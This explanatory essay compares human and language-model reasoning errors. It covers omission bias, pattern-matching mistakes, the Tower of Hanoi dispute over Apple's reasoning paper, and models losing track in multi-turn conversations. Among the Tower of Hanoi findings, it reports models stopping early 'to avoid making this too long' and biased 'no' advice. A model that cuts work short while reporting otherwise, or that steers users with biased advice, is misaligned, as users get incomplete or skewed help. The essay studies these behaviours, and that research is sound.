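Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more consistent than Grok 4.3, but nearly all of its inconsistent answers leaned towards "no". Grok's leaned both ways, which looks more like unsteadiness than omission bias. GPT-4o said "yes" to both slightly more often than "no" to both, although it was one of the models in which Cheung and colleagues had found a strong preference for inaction.

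These rates probably overstate omission bias. "No" means inaction in both versions, so a model that tended to answer "no" to any question would get the same score as one that favored inaction, and the earlier study gives good reason to expect a tendency to answer "no". Lee and colleagues also chose scenarios likely to provoke the bias. Across their eight main models, the average rate was about 30% on the chosen scenarios and 12% on the rejected ones. They did not test people, so the results cannot show whether the newer models are more biased than humans.

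Within each of three model families, the larger model was less biased. For Llama 3.1, the bias rate fell from 49% in the small version to 11% in the large one. Asking models to think step by step lowered the average rate, but asking them to answer, argue against their answer and then answer again raised it.

### The same bias, size and cause

The statement "models have human biases" can imply more than the evidence supports. A model may depart from the norm in the same direction as people but much further, or it may match them in both direction and size for an entirely different reason.

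It is often unclear whether a language model's bias runs in the same direction as the human one. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models with increasing reasoning effort. Of five biases, only anchoring ran in the human direction in every model. Framing effects were reliably reversed. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was also reversed on average, but the size of the reversal varied across test items. Each bias was tested with only five items, so a different set might give different results. Published studies also conflict on whether models prefer the status quo. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites one study in which they did and another in which they preferred change.

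The size of a bias depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested anchoring with nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 possible experiments, and a researcher could reach different conclusions by picking different ones. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Giving people and models identical questions does not fully solve this problem, because a label that people ignore may sway a model.

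Language models may acquire biases by imitating the human-written text they learn from, but tests of Llama 3.1 suggest that imitation did not cause the moral biases. Dentella and colleagues argue that patterns of word use carry traces of how people decide, and that models pick them up. If imitation caused the moral biases, a model that has only learned to predict text should already show them. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that its developer had trained further for use as a chatbot showed both omission bias and the preference for "no". The version without that training showed neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments.

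This points to the training that makes a model a pleasant and well-behaved chatbot, much of which relies on human ratings of its answers. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) had already suggested that such training might give models strong preferences even where common-sense morality offers no obvious answer. Raters who dislike harmful actions more than harmful omissions could pass this omission bias on to the model. They are unlikely to have passed on the preference for "no", because people barely have it. The comparison covers only one family of models, so other chatbots may have acquired their biases differently.

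The cause of a model's bias matters when using human experiments to predict the model's behaviour, because a bias that comes from chatbot training can change with the next release while the human bias it resembles stays the same. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, caution against replacing human participants with models in psychological research.

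### Soup on the table

The best evidence that people and models make similar mistakes comes from much simpler problems about everyday events. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 433 short problems of this kind to 46 models and divided them among 142 people. One problem says that the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asks whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it is not on the stove, but both people and models tend to say warmer.

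People got 71% of the problems right, where guessing would have given 50%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors most resembled theirs, got 61% right. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the problems into 22 groups by topic and format, and across those groups the correlation between human accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89. Agreement on individual problems was weaker, with a correlation of 0.40 in a further set of problems that differed only in an irrelevant noun.

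In that further set, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew.

To check whether people had simply been careless, Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group the questions they had got wrong again later in the session. Getting a question wrong the first time raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. But the paper's account of this retest is muddled. It gives the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another, and if the retest repeated only questions people had got wrong, there would be no correctly answered questions to compare them with.

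The stew is better evidence against carelessness. If a share *g* of people guess and everyone else knows the answer, then

accuracy = (1 − g) + g/2 = 1 − g/2

which cannot fall below 50% even if everyone guesses. An accuracy below 1% means that people were following something in the question that led them to the same wrong answer.

Their reading may have been sensible, because a person who mentions stew and then says that Ali turned on the stove usually means that Ali is about to heat the stew. Gigerenzer defended the answers about Linda in much the same way, and Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. But a shared misreading would have the same practical effect as a shared mistake, because the model and the person would still agree on an answer that the facts do not support.

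To find out why models behave this way, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a prompt. They made two kinds of change to each problem. In a problem about directions, replacing "painting" with "mountain" should not affect the answer, but replacing "north" with "south" should. They then copied one head's activity from the changed problem into the model's processing of the original and measured how much the answer changed. This showed which heads responded mainly to irrelevant content and which to the abstract relation.

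Switching off the content-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models examined most closely. The models' human-like errors and successes therefore depend on parts that respond more to a problem's content than to its structure.

Studdiford and Lupyan infer that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on matching patterns. That is plausible, but they could intervene only in the models, and nobody has switched off the corresponding process in people. People and models could make the same mistakes through different processes.

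Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 got 87% right and DeepSeek-R1 90%, and their answers resembled people's less. So the close match between people and models holds better for mid-sized models than for the strongest ones in the study.

### When the checker shares the bias

A developer can use human mistakes to decide where to test a model. The groups of problems that are hard for people are a good guide to which groups are hard for a model like Gemma 4 12B. They are a weaker guide for a stronger model but still useful, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning on the problems that people more often got wrong.

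The same overlap makes it harder for a person to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a model says that both the coffee and the stew get warmer, and that checkers object only if they would have answered differently. A single checker would catch the coffee mistake 79% of the time and the stew mistake less than 1% of the time. With three independent checkers, the chance that at least one objects rises to 99% for coffee but stays below 3% for stew. The doctor and the diagnostic AI had the same problem when their misses were correlated, but here the correlation comes from a bias that sleep would not reduce.

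Checking an answer is not quite the same as producing one, and Studdiford and Lupyan did not ask anyone to check a model's answers. A person who sees the correct answer, "colder", might stop and realise why it is right, but seeing "warmer" gives no such prompt. Some people defended their own wrong answers in writing, which gives little reason to expect that they would notice the same error in a model's answer.

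A bias that only the model has should be easier for people to spot, but they need to see its effects. Somebody who asks a chatbot "Should I quit?" gets one reasonable-sounding "no" and has no reason to also ask "Should I stay?" Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers on the moral dilemmas study, told Dolan that nobody yet knows how much such biased advice influences people.

An average-human benchmark would not catch a shared bias either. A model that commits the conjunction fallacy as often as students do would pass, and the people a hospital or court relied on to catch its errors would be prone to the same fallacy. The remedy is to test the model against the rule that the bias violates. A program can ask a model both versions of a question and flag contradictory answers. This needs no unbiased human judge and often no answer key. Where people have to check probabilities, showing them counts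 of patients instead of percentages should help.

Dentella and colleagues object that correcting a bias means choosing a norm, and that the choice is never neutral. They point out that doing nothing is also a choice in a dilemma where a self-driving car must either stay on course and hit three people or swerve and hit one. The objection is fair for omission bias, since people disagree about whether letting harm happen is as bad as causing it. They also apply it to the preference for "no", where it is much less convincing, because someone who gets a "no" to both "Should I quit?" and "Should I stay?" has received no advice, whatever their moral view.

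## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over what failure proves

When a language model fails a test, it may lack the ability being tested, or something else may have interfered. Researchers argued about this in the summer of 2025, after a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested "reasoning models" on logic puzzles. These models, which write out long working before they answer, solved small puzzles but failed almost completely on large ones. Critics replied that people fail at large puzzles too, and that nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason.

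### Eight disks and 255 moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move *n* disks, a player first moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, then the largest to the third peg, then the smaller ones on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves,

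M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, two disks take 3, three take 7, and *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. The method is the same at every size, so a taller stack only requires a longer run without mistakes.

The Apple team gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond that. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. The models also wrote shorter reasoning as they neared the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of room to write more.

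Shojaee and colleagues then put the method into the prompt as step-by-step pseudocode. They expected this to help, because following a method should take much less work than finding one. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They concluded that the models have trouble both planning logical steps and carrying them out.

The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which handled the 31 moves of the five-disk tower, failed a three-pair crossing that takes 11 moves, usually making an error by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing for models to learn from.

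### Whether people do any better

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating" to them. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he also relayed an objection from an anonymous account on X and granted that many people make mistakes with eight disks too. He answered that people invented computers and calculators to solve large, tedious problems reliably, so machines should not be allowed the same excuse. He added that people fail at these puzzles mostly because they lack memory, which computers have plenty of.

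A short conventional program solves the eight-disk puzzle without mistakes. This is Axbom's point about the pocket calculator again, and it is a good reason not to use a chatbot for the job. But the dispute was about whether the models can reason. If a person who loses track at move 50 can still reason, then a model's losing track at move 50 does not show that it can't reason.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, gave Marcus a better answer. He said the team was not arguing that people have no limits, and pointed to the experiment that gave the models a method for solving the puzzle. Someone stuck on a puzzle usually does better after an explanation, but the models did not.

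However, explaining a method helps only those who don't already know it, and the models probably knew this one, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. After a critic raised this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. Supplying a method did not help there either. But the pseudocode for this puzzle describes a trial-and-error search, in which the model tries each legal move and backs up when stuck. Because it doesn't specify which move to make, following it is hardly easier than solving the puzzle unaided, so the second experiment adds less than it seems to.

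The claim about people also lacks evidence. Shojaee and colleagues tested no human volunteers, and Marcus gives no figures. The conditions would matter too, because a person with a wooden puzzle can see where the disks are, while a model has to track them in text. A fairer test would give people pen and paper but no disks, and have them write out all 255 moves. Many sober, capable adults would probably make at least one mistake.

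Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the Apple paper had received too much attention. He cares whether models have useful applications, and he already found them useful whether or not they could solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus replied that he could still dispute claims that human-level AI is imminent even if models were somewhat useful.

### A joke with real objections in it

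The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen says he intended "obvious satire" and realised too late that readers could not tell it from serious work. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still circulating this "error-ridden joke" as a refutation. Its objections may still be right, and one of them clearly is.

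That objection concerns River Crossing. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had tested such cases and counted them as failures. The team dropped these cases from the revised paper but argued that their conclusion still holds because the models already failed with three pairs.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of tokens, the short words or pieces of words in which they produce text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce at most 64,000 tokens per answer, and Lawsen counts about 10 per move. The table applies Lawsen's figure to several puzzle sizes. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect solution for an imaginary solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

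| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.1% |

The limit rules out a full solution for 13 disks but leaves ample room for eight. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move at move 50.

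Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the method, though they may have remembered it, since such programs are common online. The Apple team also found that giving models the method made no difference. Both results suggest that the difficulty lay in carrying out the method.

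Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blame the models' failures on the ban on tools, which they say forced the models to write out thousands of steps. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run its own code, it solved a crossing with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. It began with a flawed plan, found the flaw by running a simulation, and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but ran a flawed plan without noticing the flaw.

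Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using tools to a student using software in a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration. That is a fair reason to ban tools in a test of unaided reasoning, but such a test does not show how well the models reason with tools. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-4o suggests that success with a tool also depends on the model's own reasoning.

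### Shorter stretches and small slips

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about output length directly. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking in each prompt for only the next few moves from where the last answer had ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together in conversation, they did worse, struggling from four disks upwards. Mostly they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

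The River Crossing results were very different when the researchers used only solvable versions. With a four-person boat, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across, which can take 200 correct moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. It also solved the puzzles with a two-person boat easily, so the Apple team's result for three pairs does not hold for every reasoning model of that period.

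Output limits cannot explain either of Gemini's results. It could produce a long, correct list when the pattern was simple, but it failed at the Tower of Hanoi even when each answer was short.

Small slips are a more plausible explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently, its chance of completing *m* moves is

P(success) = pᵐ

Khan and colleagues point out that even a model with a probability *p* = 0.9999 of getting each move right would solve the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this account. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, labelling the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of requested moves grew, in a pattern that fitted an accumulation of small random errors. On this view, the models could reason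 about the puzzle but eventually made a mistake, as a clerk might when copying a long column of figures.

A constant slip rate does not fit all of Apple's results, though. Eight disks take almost exactly twice as many moves as seven, so at a constant rate the chance of success with eight should be about the square of the chance with seven. By Marcus's reading of the charts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles. It should have solved up to 64% of those with eight, but it solved almost none. Shojaee and colleagues also found that its first mistake came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew, so something besides the number of moves was making each move harder.

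### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in newer models. The researchers tested six models released in 2025, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, past a threshold that differed from puzzle to puzzle.

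Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, whereas an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. This inference is weak because slips compound over many moves, following a formula given in their own paper. The imaginary solver in the table makes mistakes at the same low rate on every move, yet its success falls from 88% with seven disks to 2% with twelve. An abrupt fall could therefore come from either kind of solver.

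Models have done better on block stacking, another of the Apple team's four puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at tasks of this type. Its written reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the models in the Apple study cut theirs short as the puzzles got harder.

The eight-disk threshold describes models from the first half of 2025, not language models in general. Even in June 2025, commenters on Marcus's post said that chatbots had solved the puzzle for them with eight and nine disks, although one success is little evidence of how often a model fails.

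### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction behind this dispute, between competence and performance, famous in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired or distracted person loses track of sentences partway through but still knows the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a machine's failure may reflect the conditions of the test.

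Because some readers may object to using "knowledge" for anything but people, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard in a test. Either can occur without the other, since a student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it.

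Drunkenness and fatigue are the clearest cases of failure with competence intact. They suggest an argument by analogy for language models:

1. A drunk accountant gets sums wrong but still knows arithmetic.
2. A language model gets a task wrong.
3. The model may therefore still have the ability that the task requires.

The conclusion is true but uninformative, because a model with no ability at all would also fail the task. Anyone who claims that the model has the ability needs independent evidence that it appears when the obstacle is removed. There is plenty of such evidence for the accountant, who did the books correctly last week and will do so again once sober, but none for a model that has never succeeded at the task.

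The obstacle must also be separate from the ability being tested, and removing it must not complete the task for the person being tested. If the drunk accountant gets the sums right with a calculator, this shows only that the accountant can use a calculator, because the calculator did the arithmetic.

By this test, the Tower of Hanoi results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed after shorter answers removed one supposed obstacle. A model succeeds when it can write a program, but then the computer carries out the moves. A more informative test would separate choosing a move from keeping track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) does this by supplying the best strategy and, in one condition, showing the model only the current position and asking for one move and the resulting position. A model that did this reliably but failed on the full list of moves would be able to carry out each step but would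 lose track over a long sequence.

On the evidence so far, the models of early 2025 knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably write out a long solution move by move. Lawsen dismisses writing out the moves as typing, while Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps as part of the ability they are studying. Much of the dispute is about whether "reasoning" includes carrying out the steps, and testing models on more puzzles will not settle that. Still, the models failed on long solutions even when given the method, which counts against the expectation that they would follow clear instructions over hundreds of steps.

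### An allowance made for people

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Psychologists are careful about inferring either competence from a person's success or incompetence from a person's failure. With language models, Millière and Rathkopf say, researchers almost always use the distinction only to explain away success. They suspect the motive is a reasonable wish to avoid attributing human qualities to machines. But unless researchers can justify the asymmetry, it suggests anthropocentric bias, which is judging models by human standards without good reason.

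Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. The examples may have taught the models the skill, but the people had been trained too.

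Evidence can also come from inside a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned a general method for a kind of addition but still got new sums wrong for a while, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered. Researchers could identify the method inside the networks before test scores reflected it.

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies animal and machine minds, calls a related mistake "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an inflated picture of how well people perform. An animal or a machine then fails by a standard that most people would not meet either. The Hanoi dispute may implicitly compare models with people who can write out 255 moves without an error, and such people may be rare.

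An idealised human is sometimes the right standard. A regulator can demand more of a machine than most people achieve, as Britain does by requiring self-driving vehicles to match a careful and competent driver. But a test of whether machines can reason is flawed if its results would also imply that most people cannot reason.

### Excusing every failure

The opposite risk is that the distinction could be used to excuse any failure. Someone who believes that a model can reason could blame each failure on the wording of the prompt, the length of the answer or the lack of a tool, and no result would ever count against the belief. People would soon stop excusing a drunk accountant's wrong totals if no one had ever seen him sober and his friends had a new explanation for each error.

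Millière and Rathkopf answer that such excuses are empirical claims that researchers should test. That works when researchers agree on which demands of a task are separate from the ability being tested, but sometimes they disagree. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average people at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet and may hardly notice the effort.

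Whether counting is part of drawing analogies or an obstacle to it depends on how one defines the ability. A researcher can guard against convenient answers by naming the obstacle in advance, removing it, and accepting the result. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did roughly this with output length and found that it did not explain the models' failures.

The Apple paper's results also come from one set of puzzles, which limits how much they can show. An Alignment Forum essay, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, points out that the paper followed years of work on the limits of language models, and that larger models had since overcome many of the earlier limits. It advises caution about how far the paper should change readers' views of what these models can fundamentally do.

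### People who are not concentrating

Language models were being compared to people who aren't at their best before reasoning models existed. In February 2019, the writer Sarah Constantin published an essay about OpenAI's GPT-2, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She found that the model's text looked normal when she skimmed it, and she noticed the contradictions and nonsense only when she read carefully. She suggested that people often read and talk on autopilot in much the same way, accepting or producing sentences that sound right without working out what they mean.

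Her comparison is more informative about people than about GPT-2. It shows that fluent language is weak evidence of thought, whoever produces it, but not that GPT-2 had an ability to reason that it was failing to use. An inattentive reader can reread the paragraph carefully, but GPT-2 had no setting for increasing its reasoning effort. Later models do, so researchers can compare the same model at low and high effort, much as Williamson and colleagues compared the same volunteers drunk and sober.

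## When language models do worse than their best

A user or developer chooses a language model's reasoning effort. Even at the same settings, a model can do worse than its best because of the text it has received so far. In the best-studied case, the user explains a task a little at a time, as people often do.

### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks with complete instructions and split the instructions across several messages. One task is a school maths problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and later messages supply the facts. A model that has been given only his hourly rate and his target may answer "three hours".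 Then the user mentions the melting. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

The researchers split about 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers ran each of 15 models ten times per instruction and simulated more than 200,000 conversations in total.

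Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages, and the average loss was 39% of the original score. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 97% to 73% on Python functions. Splitting the instruction accounted for little of the loss, since models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score. The scoring also favored the longer conversations. Laban and colleagues point out in the 2026 conference version of the paper that a model got credit for its best answer at any stage of the conversation, but had only one attempt when given the full instruction.

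Laban and colleagues then asked how much of the loss came from reduced ability. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, and its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24. They conclude that the models mainly became less reliable.

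These measures favour that conclusion. Answers in four of the six tasks are either right or wrong. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs with the full instruction but in only five with the split one, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, although its chance of success halves. Aptitude drops only when the model almost never succeeds. The small fall in aptitude is therefore good evidence that the models remained competent, but a user who has one conversation can expect only average performance.

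Randomness in models' word choice explains little of the variation. When the researchers minimized it, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points with the full instruction but still about 32 with the split one. They attribute the variation to the models' tendency to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers.

### Newer models

Newer models still have the problem, though it may be less severe. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested current models and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

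Two independent repetitions gave conflicting results on whether newer models lose less. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the six tasks and scored only the final answer. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, while the newer Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna 13.7. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the four right-or-wrong tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell less, from 86.9% to 53.6%. (The paper gives GPT-5.2's starting score as 92.7%, but the model's four task scores average about 91%.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

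Liu and colleagues think the models misread what the user wants, and argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can fix this, because fragmentary messages leave the user's intention ambiguous. That may describe many real conversations, but in this experiment the user has supplied every piece by the end. Training has also worked, at least on small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, taught five of them to wait or ask until they had all the information. They then trained each model to give the same final answer in a conversation as it would if it received the same facts in a single message. This closed 75–100% of the gap on maths problems.

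Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks graded right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. In a smaller set of conversations, filler as long as the original replies helped as much as the single word, so the benefit came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the conversation. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because the models' answers vary from run to run.

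### Long inputs and red herrings

A model can also do worse than its best when a single message contains a lot of other text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on 30 problems from an olympiad-style maths set, running each one 50 times on its own and 50 times after a long stretch of added text. Accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems. The added text also made models write less reasoning before they answered. A few hundred tokens could cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions cut it by 50%.

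In everyday use, long inputs often come with harder questions, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. In the first set of logic problems in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the texts were longer whenever the proofs had more steps, and a statistical analysis misleadingly attributed nearly all the errors to length. When the researchers then asked for short and long proofs from the same text, both factors lowered accuracy by comparable amounts, with regression coefficients of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for the number of steps.

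Longer inputs harm some skills more than others. In *LEAPS* (2026), as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models remained fairly good at recalling facts but got steadily worse at tracking something that changes over the course of the text. Similarly, in the experiment by Williamson and colleagues, lost sleep hurt people's vigilance far more than their logical reasoning.

Even a short piece of irrelevant text can mislead a model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring, a passage irrelevant to the answer. Models that reason by default got about 67% right and models with no reasoning mode about 44%, but the red herring lowered every type of model's score by 11 to 14 points. Reasoning models given the red herring therefore still did better than non-reasoning models without it, much as a tired expert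 may do better than a rested beginner.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models wrote more reasoning and got more answers wrong when the prompt included irrelevant passages that resembled the question. Longer passages did not lengthen the reasoning. The researchers infer that the models mistake similar-looking text for useful information. Red herrings therefore do not seem to cause errors by shortening the reasoning, and adding more reasoning is not a general remedy for a cluttered prompt.

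### How this differs from being tired

A model in a muddled conversation seems to qualify as impaired, because it would do better on the same task with a cleaner input, just as a tired person would do better after a night's sleep. But the two cases have little else in common.

An ordinary conversation changes only the text a model works from and leaves its internal settings as they were, whereas tiredness changes the person. The experiment with "Acknowledged" suggests that the content of that text matters as well as its length. In this respect, the model is more like a rested person working from misleading information than a tired person.

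The timing also differs, because tiredness builds up over hours or days, while a model can do much worse as soon as an instruction is split in two. Laban and colleagues split 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's low score fell from 81 with the whole instruction at once to 38 with only two pieces. The passage of time has no effect by itself, so a model doesn't get worse after a night of answering different users.

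Tired people have some idea that they are tired, but they underestimate how badly they are doing. There is much less evidence on whether models can report that they have lost track. The title *Wrong and More Confident* suggests that a model's confidence may not warn users of its errors. Laban and colleagues found that telling models in advance that the user would probably give incomplete instructions over several messages improved their scores by only about 1%. However, software can count the messages and tokens in a conversation exactly, whereas no device measures fatigue as a breathalyser measures alcohol. An operator could therefore limit the length of a conversation without relying on the model's own report.

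When a model gets lost in a conversation, the user can fix the problem quickly by starting a new one. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to gather all their requirements into one instruction, then paste it into a new conversation. Repeating everything in the old conversation works less well. For GPT-4o, a final message that restated all the pieces raised the score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the same pieces in a new conversation scored 90.9%. Keeping the earlier exchange therefore lowered the score by roughly 14 points. A doctor still remembers the patient after a night's sleep, but a new conversation contains only what the user or the software carries over, and some of the deleted replies may have been useful.

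Fatigue affects people individually, so one nurse may have slept badly while the nurse at the next bed is fine. Similarly, when a language model gets lost in one conversation, its conversations with other users are unaffected. But all copies of the model share the same weakness, so a way of asking that confuses one copy will tend to confuse the others.

Faults in the software around a model can affect many users at once. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes two months of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic traced them to three such faults. One began on 26 March with a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every later message, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". The model itself had not changed,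 though a user might well have called it tired.

Calling a model "tired" suggests the wrong remedies. A pause does nothing for a model, and a limit on working hours doesn't address trouble that can start with the second message. The word also implies that impairment is the exception, which is reasonable for people, who are usually rested at work. But chatbot users often leave out details at first and add them later, so a chatbot's score on complete instructions may reflect conditions that its users seldom provide.

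### Matching the conditions

These losses create a problem for any comparison between a model and a person. Suppose someone compares a model at its best with a tired person. The difference in their scores has two parts:

best model − tired person = (best model − rested person) + (rested person − tired person)

The first bracket compares the model and the person at their best. The second is the person's loss from tiredness, which has nothing to do with the model but counts entirely in its favour. Comparing a rested person with a model in a muddled conversation has the opposite effect, because it counts the model's loss but not the person's. A fair test of which is better should therefore compare both at their best or both in working conditions.

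The table uses GPT-5.2's maths scores from Liu and colleagues, which were 94.5% when it got the whole problem at once and 69.6% when it got the problem in pieces. The human scores are invented, because these experiments compared models only with themselves. The table assumes that a rested person given whole problems solves 97% of them, and that a tired person given the problems in pieces solves 85%.

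| | Model, whole problem (94.5%) | Model, problem in pieces (69.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rested person (97%) | Person ahead by 2.5 points | Person ahead by 27.4 points |
| Tired person (85%) | Model ahead by 9.5 points | Person ahead by 15.4 points |

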